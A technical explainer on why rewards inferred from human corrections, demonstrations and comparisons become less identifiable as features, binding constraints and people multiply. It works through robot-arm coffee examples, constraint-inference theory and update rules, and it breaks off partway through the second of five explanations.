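# Why preferences inferred from feedback become less reliable as objectives, constraints and people multiply

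## What a correction can tell a learner

Machines that work for people often have to infer what those people want from small pieces of feedback, such as a push, an edit, a choice between two options or a finished example. Researchers call this reward learning. It tends to become less reliable as a situation involves more objectives, obstacles, people and rules.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop with a person sitting just behind it. As the mug comes level with the screen, the person pushes the arm aside. The mug now follows a wider curve, farther from both the laptop and the person. It also moves a little closer to the table top, because people rarely push a jointed arm in exactly one direction.

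A conventional controller treats a person's push on a robot arm as a disturbance. The arm yields, then returns to its planned path once the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that this wastes information. People usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what the robot should have been aiming for.

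The correction could have several motives, a motive being the reason a person gave a particular piece of feedback. The person may want hot coffee kept away from the laptop, away from their own lap, or both. The arm may have been blocking the screen, or the mug may have been high enough to smash if it slipped. The person may just like robots to move in wide curves, or may have knocked the arm by accident. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes almost the same scene, in which a single example of the mug's path could mean "stay close to the human", "avoid the laptop", both, or merely "make curved paths". These motives all fit the one path, but they imply different things about how the arm should move in future.

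### Scoring a path

To compare motives, a learner needs a way to represent them. Most of this research describes a preference (what a person wants) with a reward function, a rule that scores states, actions or outcomes by how much the person wants them. The score depends on features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour or surroundings. The coffee scene that Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate in *Asking Smarter Questions* has four features: the horizontal distance from the arm's hand to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. Each feature has a weight, a number that determines how strongly and in which direction the feature affects the score.

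The usual reward function simply adds these up:

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙΦₙ(ξ)

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a whole path of the arm, Φ₁(ξ) is the first feature summed over every moment of that path, w₁ is its weight, and n is the number of features. If the first feature is distance from the laptop, a large positive w₁ means the person badly wants the coffee kept away from it, zero means they don't care, and a negative weight means they want the mug close to it.

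A constraint, such as a wall beside the table, is a limit that behaviour must respect whatever the reward. The arm cannot go through the wall, however much weight the reward gives to distance from the laptop.

The push is a correction, meaning feedback that changes what the machine was doing. If the person had guided the arm by hand through the whole trip, that would have been a demonstration, a complete example of the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to pursue it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and learns behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inverse problem inherently ill-posed, since several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) put this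 in everyday terms by noting that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

### From a push to a belief

The learner also needs a model of how a person's preferences produce their pushes. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two paths being compared. In a demonstration, they are all the paths the person could have shown, and in a correction, all the pushes the person could have made. The learner can't see the full set of options for a demonstration or a correction, so it has to assume what they were, and a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the wrong preferences.

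The standard model of the choice assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward.

P(c | w) = exp(β·R(ξ_c)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ_c′))

The left side is the probability that a person with weights w chooses option c, which results in the path ξ_c. A push is a force at one moment, so the learner first has to work out the full path it implies. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the set, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. Only differences in reward matter. If one path's reward is one unit higher than another's and β is 1, the person is e (about 2.7) times as likely to choose it.

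Suppose there are only two options, the planned path and the path after the push, and β is 1. The push adds one unit to the summed distance from the laptop and one unit to the summed distance from the person. For someone who cares only about the laptop (weight 1 there, 0 elsewhere), the new path scores one unit higher, so the push has a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, under the model. The probability is the same for someone who cares only about their own lap, and for someone with a weight of one half on each, because the new path still scores one unit higher.

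Bayes' rule turns these into beliefs by multiplying each motive's starting probability by the probability of the push under that motive, then dividing by the total so that the results sum to one. With three motives that each start at 1/3, every product is about 0.24 and the total is 0.73, so each motive stays at 1/3.

The push is still some evidence. A fourth candidate could be an accidental knock by someone with no preference between the paths, in which case the probability of the push is 0.5. If all four candidates start at 0.25, the accident drops to 0.19 and each of the others rises to 0.27. The learner now has some reason to think that the person cares about something, but the push hasn't helped it tell whether that something is the laptop.

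In general, if k motives start equally likely and each gives the push the same probability p, then the probability of each motive after the push is (p/k) ÷ (k × p/k) = 1/k, the same as before. Because p cancels, the person's reliability makes no difference, and a hundred repeats of the same push would also leave the probabilities unchanged. The weights are not identifiable from such data, meaning that even an unlimited supply would not recover them.

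Feedback usually gives a learner some evidence about which motive is right. Suppose k motives are equally probable before a correction, and the right one makes that correction twice as probable as each of the others does. After the correction, the right motive has probability 2/(k + 1).

| Motives that fit | Right motive before the push | After one push | Pushes needed to pass 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
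| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 2/11 | 7 |

The push is equally strong evidence in every row, since it doubles the odds of the right motive against each alternative. With two motives, that is enough for a decent guess. With ten, the right motive becomes the most likely one, but a learner that acts on it still has a 9 in 11 chance of being wrong.

The last column assumes that every further push is equally informative and, once the motive is fixed, independent of the others. Under that assumption, going from two motives to ten takes three more pushes, and 242 motives would need only twelve in all. A long list of candidates is therefore a fairly mild problem so long as each piece of feedback separates the right motive from the rest. More serious problems arise when feedback leaves motives tied or nearly tied, or when the formula is a poor description of the person pushing.

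### Four kinds of crowding

Crowding means an increase in the number of features, binding constraints, people or stated rules that bear on the same feedback. These four kinds of crowding interfere with different parts of the calculation.

Each added feature increases the number of motives that could explain a correction. Hwang and colleagues give their simulated people five features, each of which a person can want more of, want less of, or ignore. Excluding the person who ignores all five, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, and a sixth feature would make it 728. Some features are distractors, which are present in the scene but don't matter to the person. The simulated table in *Asking Smarter Questions* also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and a push away from the laptop may well be a push away from the apple too. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in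 Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated arm to reach for a target and found that its performance fell almost linearly as they left more irrelevant features in the learner's input.

A constraint binds when the behaviour meets it exactly, as when the person pushes the arm until it touches the wall. Binding constraints make the behaviours predicted from different motives more alike, without changing which motives are on the list.

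The formula has only one set of weights, so it can't represent each person's preferences when they differ. If a colleague across the table wants the coffee within reach and pushes the arm back by the same amount, the weight on laptop distance that best fits both pushes is zero, which describes neither person.

Even when people state their rules, a machine may still have to infer which ones matter more. If someone tells it to keep the mug upright, stay clear of the laptop, never pass in front of anyone and be quick, it has to keep track of all four rules and decide which to relax when the only quick route passes in front of somebody. This problem matters most for language models, which receive much of their guidance as written instructions.

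### Three ways for an inference to degrade

"Less reliable" can mean that the learner infers the wrong weights, behaves wrongly in the setting where it learned, or behaves wrongly in a new setting. A learner can have one of these problems without having all three.

Wrong weights are sometimes harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets differ only in unit and starting point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity does no damage if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. If the arm will only ever make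 this one trip across this table, it may not matter why the person pushed.

People notice wrong behaviour in the same setting. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has learned from demonstrations to keep the cup reliably upright but still passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. A learned reward can score well on a standard test and still produce this sort of failure. Tien and colleagues trained reward functions on about 52,000 comparisons between paths in three simulated tasks, and these functions predicted unseen comparisons with 93 to 98 per cent accuracy. They then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards. In the reaching task the robot succeeded 10 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. The figures were 60 and 99 per cent for feeding a person, and 1 and 97 per cent for scratching an itch.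 In the feeding task nearly every recorded path had approached the mouth from the front, so the learner used the signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of the size of the gap. That measure rates a spoon behind the person's head as better than one at the mouth. Maximising the reward took the robot to places that the comparisons had hardly covered.

The remaining case is harder to catch, because an arm that has learned the wrong preference can still behave flawlessly in the original setting. In the coffee scene, the laptop is in front of the person, so the two distances rise and fall together. An arm that has learned "protect the person" takes the same wide curve as one that has learned "protect the laptop", so observing them at that table can't tell them apart. If someone moves the laptop to a side desk, the arm that learned to protect the laptop still steers around it, while the other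 carries coffee over the keyboard.

The learner can also identify the right object but infer the wrong rule. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees people keep coffee away from a laptop and learns "avoid laptops" when they meant "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". Under the learned rule, the robot would have no reason to keep coffee away from a camera.

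Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models of behaviour, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly may lead to the wrong behaviour in a new environment if actions have different consequences there, even in a single state. This is a worst-case result, and it relies on rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, their argument no longer applies. As a partial remedy, demonstrations from as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity about the reward, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

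### Five explanations

Research on robots, on preference learning from many people and on language models suggests five reasons why inferred preferences become less reliable as objectives, constraints and people multiply, and several can apply at once. Binding constraints conceal how strong a preference is, because a robot arm that has reached a wall stops in the same place whether the preference is mild or strong. One correction changes many things at once, so a push meant to protect the laptop also changes the mug's height and its distance from everyone nearby. People attend to only part of a crowded task, and the learner can treat what they neglect as unimportant to them. There may be no single preference behind the feedback, either because several people gave it or because one person gave it in circumstances that the learner's data leave out. Even when people state their constraints outright,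 the learner can fail to account for some as the list grows.

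## First explanation: binding constraints conceal how strong a preference is

A learner judges how much a person wants something partly by how far they go to get it. A binding constraint limits this evidence by stopping the person from going further. Some ambiguity would remain even in an open room with no constraints, so it helps to measure that ambiguity first.

### Ambiguity without constraints

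A reward function that gives every action the same reward is consistent with anything a person might do, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Rescaling rewards, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit mentioned earlier, is a milder problem and makes no difference to what somebody who always picks the best option will choose.

The noisily rational model fixes much of this. For tasks with many steps, researchers often use a version called entropy regularisation, in which the person maximises expected reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how evenly they spread those choices over the available actions. For a single choice, this gives the exponential formula introduced earlier, with β = 1/λ. If the reward is constant, the model now predicts that people choose at random, which the learner can check. Doubling the rewards makes people choose the best option more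 often, so the learner can tell how strongly someone prefers it from how often they choose something else.

For the same reason, Skalse and colleagues find that a learner can infer more from noisy comparisons between paths than from perfect ones, which reveal only the order of preference. But the learner has to know λ. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that otherwise a rescaled reward can fit equally well if the noise changes to match.

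One kind of ambiguity survives even when the learner knows λ. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γη(s′) − η(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step it is delayed, and η can assign any number to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and η is 5 at the halfway point of the mug's trip and 0 everywhere else. Reaching halfway now adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the two cancel. The best path is unchanged, but a learner that settled on r′ would infer that the person strongly wants the mug to reach the halfway point and strongly dislikes its leaving.

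Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of this ambiguity there is in one environment. They assume that the learner knows how the environment works, knows γ and λ, and has watched for long enough to know π(a|s), the probability that the person takes action a in state s. The learner can then pick any value v(s) for each state, meaning how good it is to be there once everything that follows is counted. For every such choice, exactly one reward function fits both the values and the behaviour:

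r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. The last two terms are potential shaping. The learner can't remove them because the behaviour carries no information about v. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the learner observes only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n rewards free. A grid of 36 cells with four possible moves has 144 unknown rewards and 108 independent observations, which leaves 36 degrees of freedom.

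Economists had encountered the problem much earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result jointly to Cao and colleagues and to work by Magnac and Thesmar from 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the rewards for situations that never arise are also undetermined.

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether ambiguity is harmless. It is harmless if all the reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same outcome of interest, such as the route the arm will take. Potential shaping passes this test as long as the environment stays the same, because it never changes which route is best. Skalse and Abate, who develop the framework further, leave environments with constraints to future work.

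### What a binding constraint adds

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) deals with that case. In its model, each constraint i assigns a cost Ψᵢ(s, a) to every action a in every state s, and the person has to keep the average cost at or below a limit. If the cost is 1 whenever the mug is over the laptop and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.02 lets the mug spend at most 2 per cent of its time there, with later moments counting for less because of discounting.

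Their Theorem 4.5 describes every reward function for which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal. It assumes, roughly, that some behaviour meets all the constraints with room to spare. Writing μ for the share of time that the person spends taking each action in each state, the theorem is:

μ is optimal for r ⟺ r ∈ ∂f(μ) + U + C(μ) + E(μ)

The plus signs mean that r is a sum with one part taken from each set. The function f is the regulariser, which here is λ times the entropy with a minus sign, and ∂f(μ) is its slope at the observed behaviour. With entropy this is the familiar λ ln π(a|s), up to a constant. U contains every possible potential shaping. C(μ) contains the costs of the binding constraints, each multiplied by any number that is zero or more. E(μ) covers actions that the person never takes, whose rewards could be lower still without changing anything. With entropy regularisation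 people take every action occasionally, so E(μ) vanishes and the formula becomes:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + (any potential shaping) + α₁Ψ₁(s, a) + … + αₘΨₘ(s, a)

The sum runs over the m binding constraints, and the learner knows only that the multipliers α aren't negative. Each binding constraint therefore adds a direction in which the reward can change while the behaviour stays the same, unless the existing directions already cover it. The reward can move only one way along this direction. The person is already doing as much of the restricted activity as they can, so making it more attractive has no effect, but making it unattractive enough would cause them to do less of it, which the learner would notice.

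### One cap, then two

The paper's example has one state and two actions, which could be two routes for the robot arm. Suppose the person values route A at 0 and route B at 2, with λ equal to 1. Without any constraint, they would choose B on 88 per cent of trips. But B crosses a shared walkway, and a rule allows it on at most 75 per cent of trips, so they choose it on exactly 75 per cent.

A learner that doesn't account for the rule infers a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, from the odds of three to one, when the true gap is 2. A learner that does account for it can infer only that the gap is at least 1.10, because a gap of 2, 20 or 200 would produce the same 75 per cent.

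The size of the error depends on the cap. If the rule allowed B on at most half of all trips, the learner that ignores the rule would infer that the person was indifferent. With a cap of one quarter, it would infer a gap of −1.10, meaning that the person preferred A.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this happens in general. When the regulariser is strictly convex, as entropy is, people under constraints behave exactly as if they had no constraints and a different reward, equal to the true reward minus a penalty for each binding constraint. Here the penalty on B is about 0.90, the difference between 2 and 1.10. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method recovers the reward with the penalties already subtracted.

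With more options and more caps, the learner can lose even the order of preference. Suppose there are three routes that the person values at 0, 1 and 3, λ is still 1, and rules limit B and C to at most 30 per cent of trips each. Since only differences count, set the reward for A at 0. A learner that knows the rules could then draw the following conclusions:

| Binding caps | Share of trips on A, B, C | What the learner can infer |
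|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 | B is worth 1, C is worth 3 |
| C only | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | B is worth 1, C is worth at least 0.47 |
| B and C | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | B and C are each worth at least −0.29 |

With one cap, the learner still infers exactly how much the person values B, because the person is free to trade A against B. For C, it infers only a lower limit, which is too low to show whether the person values C more than B.

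With both caps in place, someone with rewards of (0, 1, 3) makes the same choices as someone with (0, 3, 1), who prefers B to C, someone with (0, 0, 0), who has no preference, and someone with (0, −0.1, −0.2), who likes A best. All six rankings of the three routes fit the data, however many trips the learner watches. A learner that ignored the caps would do worse, because it would confidently infer (0, −0.29, −0.29) and report that this person's favourite route was A.

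### Aversion or prohibition?

These examples assume that somebody could tell the learner what the constraints are. A wall is easy to see, but a house rule or a locked door may not be, so the learner may not know whether a person avoids something because they dislike it or because they are prevented from doing it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of constraints when the learner's description of the situation leaves something out. Two methods may then predict identical behaviour, with one attributing it to a preference and the other to a constraint.

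A prohibition and a strong dislike can produce almost the same behaviour. Suppose a direct route earns 10 and a detour earns 9, and a noisily rational person with β = 1 takes the detour on five trips in a row. If they had no special reason to avoid the direct route, they would take the detour with probability 0.27 each time, and the chance of five in a row would be 0.0014. If the direct route is forbidden, that chance is 1. If it is allowed but they dislike it by 6 points, the chance is 0.97. The five trips are therefore strong evidence, by odds of about 700 to 1, that the person has some special reason to avoid the direct route, but they favour prohibition over strong dislike by only 1.03 to 1. It would take about 340 detours in a row to raise those odds to 10 to 1. A single direct trip would rule out a prohibition, but someone with a strong dislike rarely makes one.

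The distinction matters when circumstances change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rewards, 10 for the direct route and 9 for the detour, for a person who always takes the detour. One learner infers that the direct route is forbidden, while another infers a penalty of, say, 1.5, which lowers that route's value to 8.5. So both take the detour. In a new environment where the detour earns only 8, the first learner still takes it, but the second switches to the direct route. If that route really was forbidden, the second learner has broken the rule.

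Most methods for inferring constraints assume that the reward is already known, which avoids the need to distinguish dislike from prohibition. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that without this assumption, many combinations of rewards and constraints would explain the same demonstrations. The assumption is still common. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the problem as recovering a constraint from someone maximising a known reward.

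*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) developed the approach that much of this work builds on. The algorithm starts with a known reward and a map without the unknown constraints, and calculates how likely a noisily rational person would be to take each path. It then finds the constraint that rules out the most probability without ruling out any path the person took, adds it to the map, and repeats the process. If a constraint rules out paths with a combined probability of 60 per cent, every remaining path becomes 2.5 times as likely.

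Without a further assumption, such a method would forbid everything the person never did, since that makes their actual behaviour as likely as possible. Researchers therefore add a minimal-constraint assumption, which favours the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a person who detours around the middle of a grid. Forbidding the middle row explains the detour, while a ban on the top or bottom row would also fit the path but explains little, because the person had no reason to go there.

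This is a sensible way to choose between possible constraints, but it can't correct a mistake about the reward. If the learner assumes that the person with the coffee cares only about speed, a wide curve around the laptop looks like obedience to a rule, even if the person is just nervous about spills. The approach also misses real rules that nobody was tempted to break. Scobee and Sastry's method needs every demonstration to respect a constraint, so a single lapse can make it infer a weaker one.

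Their test with recordings of real people used a better source for the reward. They first learned it from people walking through an empty space, then used later recordings to detect an obstacle that had appeared there. Someone who can watch the same behaviour before and after a constraint appears doesn't have to guess the preference behind it. But many constraints are there from the start, so there is no earlier behaviour to compare.

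Newer methods try to learn preferences and constraints together. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that everyone in a group obeys the same constraints but weighs the objectives differently. Differences between people can then reveal preferences, and whatever they all avoid may be a constraint. The method searches for constraints among the states that nobody visited, so a state that everyone merely dislikes remains a candidate. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that earlier work had to separate the task from safety in advance, either by giving the learner the task reward or by having people label the two kinds of preference separately.

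Even a correctly inferred constraint may not be the rule the person had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods tend to recover both the failure itself and the states from which it can no longer be avoided. For a fast-moving mug, this includes positions well short of the laptop, because the arm couldn't stop in time. A slower arm, or one with better brakes, could safely move the mug into some of those positions, so a constraint learned on one machine may not suit another.

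### Does it matter if the behaviour matches?

An obvious objection is that nobody needs the true reward if the machine does the right thing. Skalse and Abate accept this for imitation, where the inferred preferences only have to help the machine copy the person. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a result that supports it. If the learner knows the constraints, the following number of demonstrations is enough to learn behaviour that falls at most ε short of the person's own, with probability at least 1 − δ:

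N = (32R²/ε²) · ln(2d/δ), rounded up

R is the largest value that any feature can take and d is the number of features. The result also requires sufficiently long demonstrations and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Since d appears only inside a logarithm, the number of demonstrations grows slowly as features are added. With R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, going from 5 features to 50 raises it from about 17,000 to about 24,000. These numbers are large, but they are guarantees for the worst case, and many tasks may need far fewer demonstrations. Having many features therefore doesn't make it much harder to copy someone in the setting where the learner watched them.

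The guarantee holds only in that setting. Without the two caps in the three-route example, the person with rewards of (0, 1, 3) will choose C on 84 per cent of trips. A learner that had inferred rewards of (0, 3, 1), which matched the person's behaviour perfectly under the caps, will choose C on only 11 per cent. Measured by the person's rewards, the learner's trips are worth 1.19 on average, compared with 2.65 for the person's own trips.

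Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.12 states how much the learner must know to avoid this. Suppose we want every reward function that fits the old behaviour to lead to the same behaviour as the true reward after any small change in how actions work and any change in the limits. For strictly convex regularisers that, like entropy, keep every action in use, this is possible if and only if each of those functions equals the true reward plus a constant. That condition always fails when there is more than one state and the reward could be any function, because potential shaping produces rewards that fit the old behaviour but differ from the true reward by more than a constant.

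Potential shaping causes trouble here, though it was harmless before, because a reward for each state and action reflects where that action led in the old environment. For example, if moving left used to lead to the halfway point, the learner that gave the arm an extra 4.5 for reaching that point would attach the bonus to the action "move left". If moving left now leads somewhere else, the arm still receives the bonus but never receives the matching penalty for leaving the halfway point. A reward that depended on the state reached would avoid this mistake. But Skalse and colleagues show that rewards of that kind allow the worst-case failure described earlier, because a learner can raise the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lower it for another without changing the average, and the old behaviour would look the same.

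The theorem's standard is demanding because it requires success in every nearby environment and under every possible limit. Many actual changes will be less demanding. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, without constraints, a reward learned from one person in one environment still works approximately in a new environment with similar enough dynamics. So the objection holds for a machine that will keep doing the same job under the same rules, and to some extent for one whose surroundings change a little. It fails for a machine that must act after a binding constraint disappears, which is when the strength of the hidden preference starts to matter.

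### Limiting what the reward can depend on

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour themselves respond to this pessimistic result by pointing out that the learner rarely needs to consider every conceivable reward. If it knows which features the person might care about, it has to find only the weights on those features, and when there are only a few weights, the ambiguity may disappear.

In the three-route example, suppose only C has a cap and the learner knows that the reward is an unknown weight times a single feature, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. The person chooses B about 2.7 times as often as A, so B's reward is 1 higher than A's and the weight must be 1. The learner can therefore use the free choice between A and B to work out that C's reward is 3, even though the cap hides it. If B has a cap as well, no free choice is left, and the learner can infer only that the weight is at least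 −0.10.

The general condition (Proposition 4.14 in the 2023 paper) uses the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions among its columns:

rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

The columns of Φ are the features, and the columns of Ξ are the potential shapings and the constraint costs. The condition holds when no combination of features that changes the reward could also be produced by combining shapings and constraint costs. The learner can then recover the reward exactly.

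This condition becomes harder to meet as independent constraints are added. There are nk directions in total, and potential shaping takes up n of them. Each independent constraint takes up one more, so m constraints leave room for at most nk − n − m independent features. A single choice between three routes has room for two features without constraints, one with a single cap and none with two. Larger problems usually have plenty of room, and the greater danger is that a feature overlaps with a constraint. If the person dislikes having the mug over the laptop and a rule also limits the time it spends there, the feature and the constraint cost are the same column, so the condition fails. This may be common, because people often make rules about the things they care about.

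The condition also requires the learner to know the right features, the constraints and how the environment works, and the person to behave as the model says. The basic result assumes exact knowledge of the person's behaviour, which no finite set of demonstrations provides. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that checking the condition requires knowledge a learner may not have, and suggest learning from several people in different environments instead. Villin and colleagues also pursue this approach.

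They tested the theory in a simulated grid of 36 cells. An agent could move in four directions, and each move had a 90 per cent chance of working and a 10 per cent chance of ending in a random neighbouring cell. Two cells had a reward of 0.5 and the rest had none. The agent could spend at most 2 per cent of its time in each of two rectangular areas. The learners saw the agent's exact behaviour. Some took the constraints into account and others ignored them. Some could assign rewards only to the 20 cells around the edge, which satisfied the rank condition. Others could assign rewards to all 36 cells, which did not satisfy it.

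The table shows each learner's shortfall in score, first under the original constraints and then after the experimenters effectively removed them. The score is the agent's true reward plus the entropy bonus.

| Learner | Shortfall with constraints | Shortfall without constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints, 20 features | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Knows the constraints, 36 features | Almost 0 | 0.002 |
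| Ignores the constraints, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints, 36 features | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Among the learners that ignored the constraints, the one with more features did ten times better in the original setting but twice as badly in the new one. Its extra features allowed it to represent the off-limits areas as ones the agent disliked, so it copied the agent well for the wrong reason. Anyone choosing between the two by how well they matched the demonstrations would have picked the one that did worse in the new setting.

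The experiment gives weaker support to the rank condition. The learner that knew the constraints but failed the rank condition lost only 0.002 when the constraints were removed. In this grid, knowing the constraints mattered far more than having a reward that was identifiable in theory. The test was also small. It used a simulated agent that fitted the model perfectly, and it changed the constraints but not how actions worked.

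A second experiment used between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations instead of the agent's exact behaviour. With more demonstrations, the learners that knew the constraints matched the agent's behaviour more closely, as the theory predicted, while those that ignored the constraints still made large errors. How close the learners came to the true reward depended heavily on how the experimenters limited the reward's weights. Capping the sum of the weights' absolute values worked much better than capping the sum of their squares. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to sparsity, since the first cap favours rewards with few non-zero weights, and the true reward had just two. The same assumption could mislead the learner when a person cares about many things at once.

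## Second explanation: one correction changes many things at once

Most pushes happen well away from any wall, so people can show how much they want something. But the same push also changes other features, and the learner has to work out which change the person meant.

Much of the research on this problem builds on the method of Losey and colleagues, who published parts of it in 2017 and 2018. They wanted a robot arm to learn from a push quickly enough to change the rest of the same trip. Their arm keeps a single best guess of the weights and adjusts it after each push. Ideally it would keep a probability for every possible set of weights, as in the coffee example, but that calculation takes far too long for a real arm with continuous weights.

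### From a force to new weights

Because the reward function scores whole paths, the arm starts by bending its planned path in the direction of the push:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U

Here ξ_r is the path the robot had planned, and ξ_h is its estimate of the path the human wants. U lists the force at each moment of the trip, which is zero when the person isn't pushing, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the force over neighbouring moments, so the path makes a smooth detour between the same start and end points instead of jumping sideways at one point and straight back.

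The arm then adds up each feature along both paths and takes the difference:

ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)

If the mug is farther from the laptop on the bent path, the person presumably wants it farther away. Each weight moves in proportion to the change in its feature:

w_new = w_old + αΔΦ

The learning rate α controls the step size. The arm then plans the best path under the new weights and follows it. Because it replans the whole trip, a push near one obstacle can also keep it away from a second obstacle it hasn't reached yet.

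This update follows from the noisily rational model after some approximations. The arm chooses weights that make the bent path score higher than the planned one by as much as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier estimate. Raising one weight by d adds d × ΔΦ to the difference in scores and d²/2α to the penalty, so the best choice is d = αΔΦ.

In the coffee example, a learner that tracked probabilities left the motives tied when a push fitted all of them equally well. An arm that keeps only one estimate has to break the tie, and this formula does so by attributing the push to every feature that changed.

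### Two readings of one push

Losey and colleagues call that rule all-at-once learning. They compare it with one-at-a-time learning, which assumes the person meant each push to change only one feature. Under this second rule, the arm uses the same formula but updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

Suppose the arm already has the right weights for everything except the laptop, which it ignores. The person pushes it away from the laptop, the learning rate is 0.5, and the push changes four features:

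| Feature | Change | Weight before | After all-at-once | After one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | +1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance from person | +0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Height above table | −0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Uprightness of cup | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

One-at-a-time learning changes only the weight that was wrong, while all-at-once learning also changes other weights, as if the person wanted more room, liked the mug low and worried less about spills. The person may have to push again to undo those extra changes.

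The result depends on the intended change being the largest. If the same push had increased the distance from the person by 1.1, one-at-a-time learning would have raised that weight to 0.75 and left the laptop's at 0, so the arm would have learned nothing that the person meant to teach. All-at-once learning would have raised the laptop's weight to 0.5. Which change is largest also depends on the units, since a height changes by a bigger number in centimetres than in metres. Losey and colleagues scale their features to be equally sensitive, but someone has to redo the scaling whenever a feature is added.

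Their original idea was more careful than picking the largest change. For each feature, the arm would calculate how the best path would change if only that feature's weight changed, then choose the feature whose predicted pattern best matched the push. This was too slow during a trip, so they assumed that changing one weight mainly changes its own feature. That assumption is reasonable for a cup's angle and height, but much less so for the distances to a laptop and to an apple beside it.

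### Tests with two or three features

The first experiment tested whether pushes are worth learning from. Ten people corrected a real robot arm that either learned from their pushes or gave way and then returned to its original path. There was only one task feature to learn at a time, so the two learning rules were identical. People used less force and spent less time pushing the arm that learned. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the other arm, but didn't find it more predictable.

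To compare the rules, Losey and colleagues simulated a robot that carried coffee across a flat world. Its path could depend on the length of the trip, the height above the table and the distance from the person. The simulated person wanted the coffee lower and didn't care how close it came to them. When the person corrected the robot perfectly, the two rules gave the same result. The researchers then made the person's pushes noisy, so that they tended to pull the robot towards the person's body. Over 100 runs, the person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. The all-at-once robot had first learned, wrongly, that the distance from the person mattered, and the person then had to correct that mistake.

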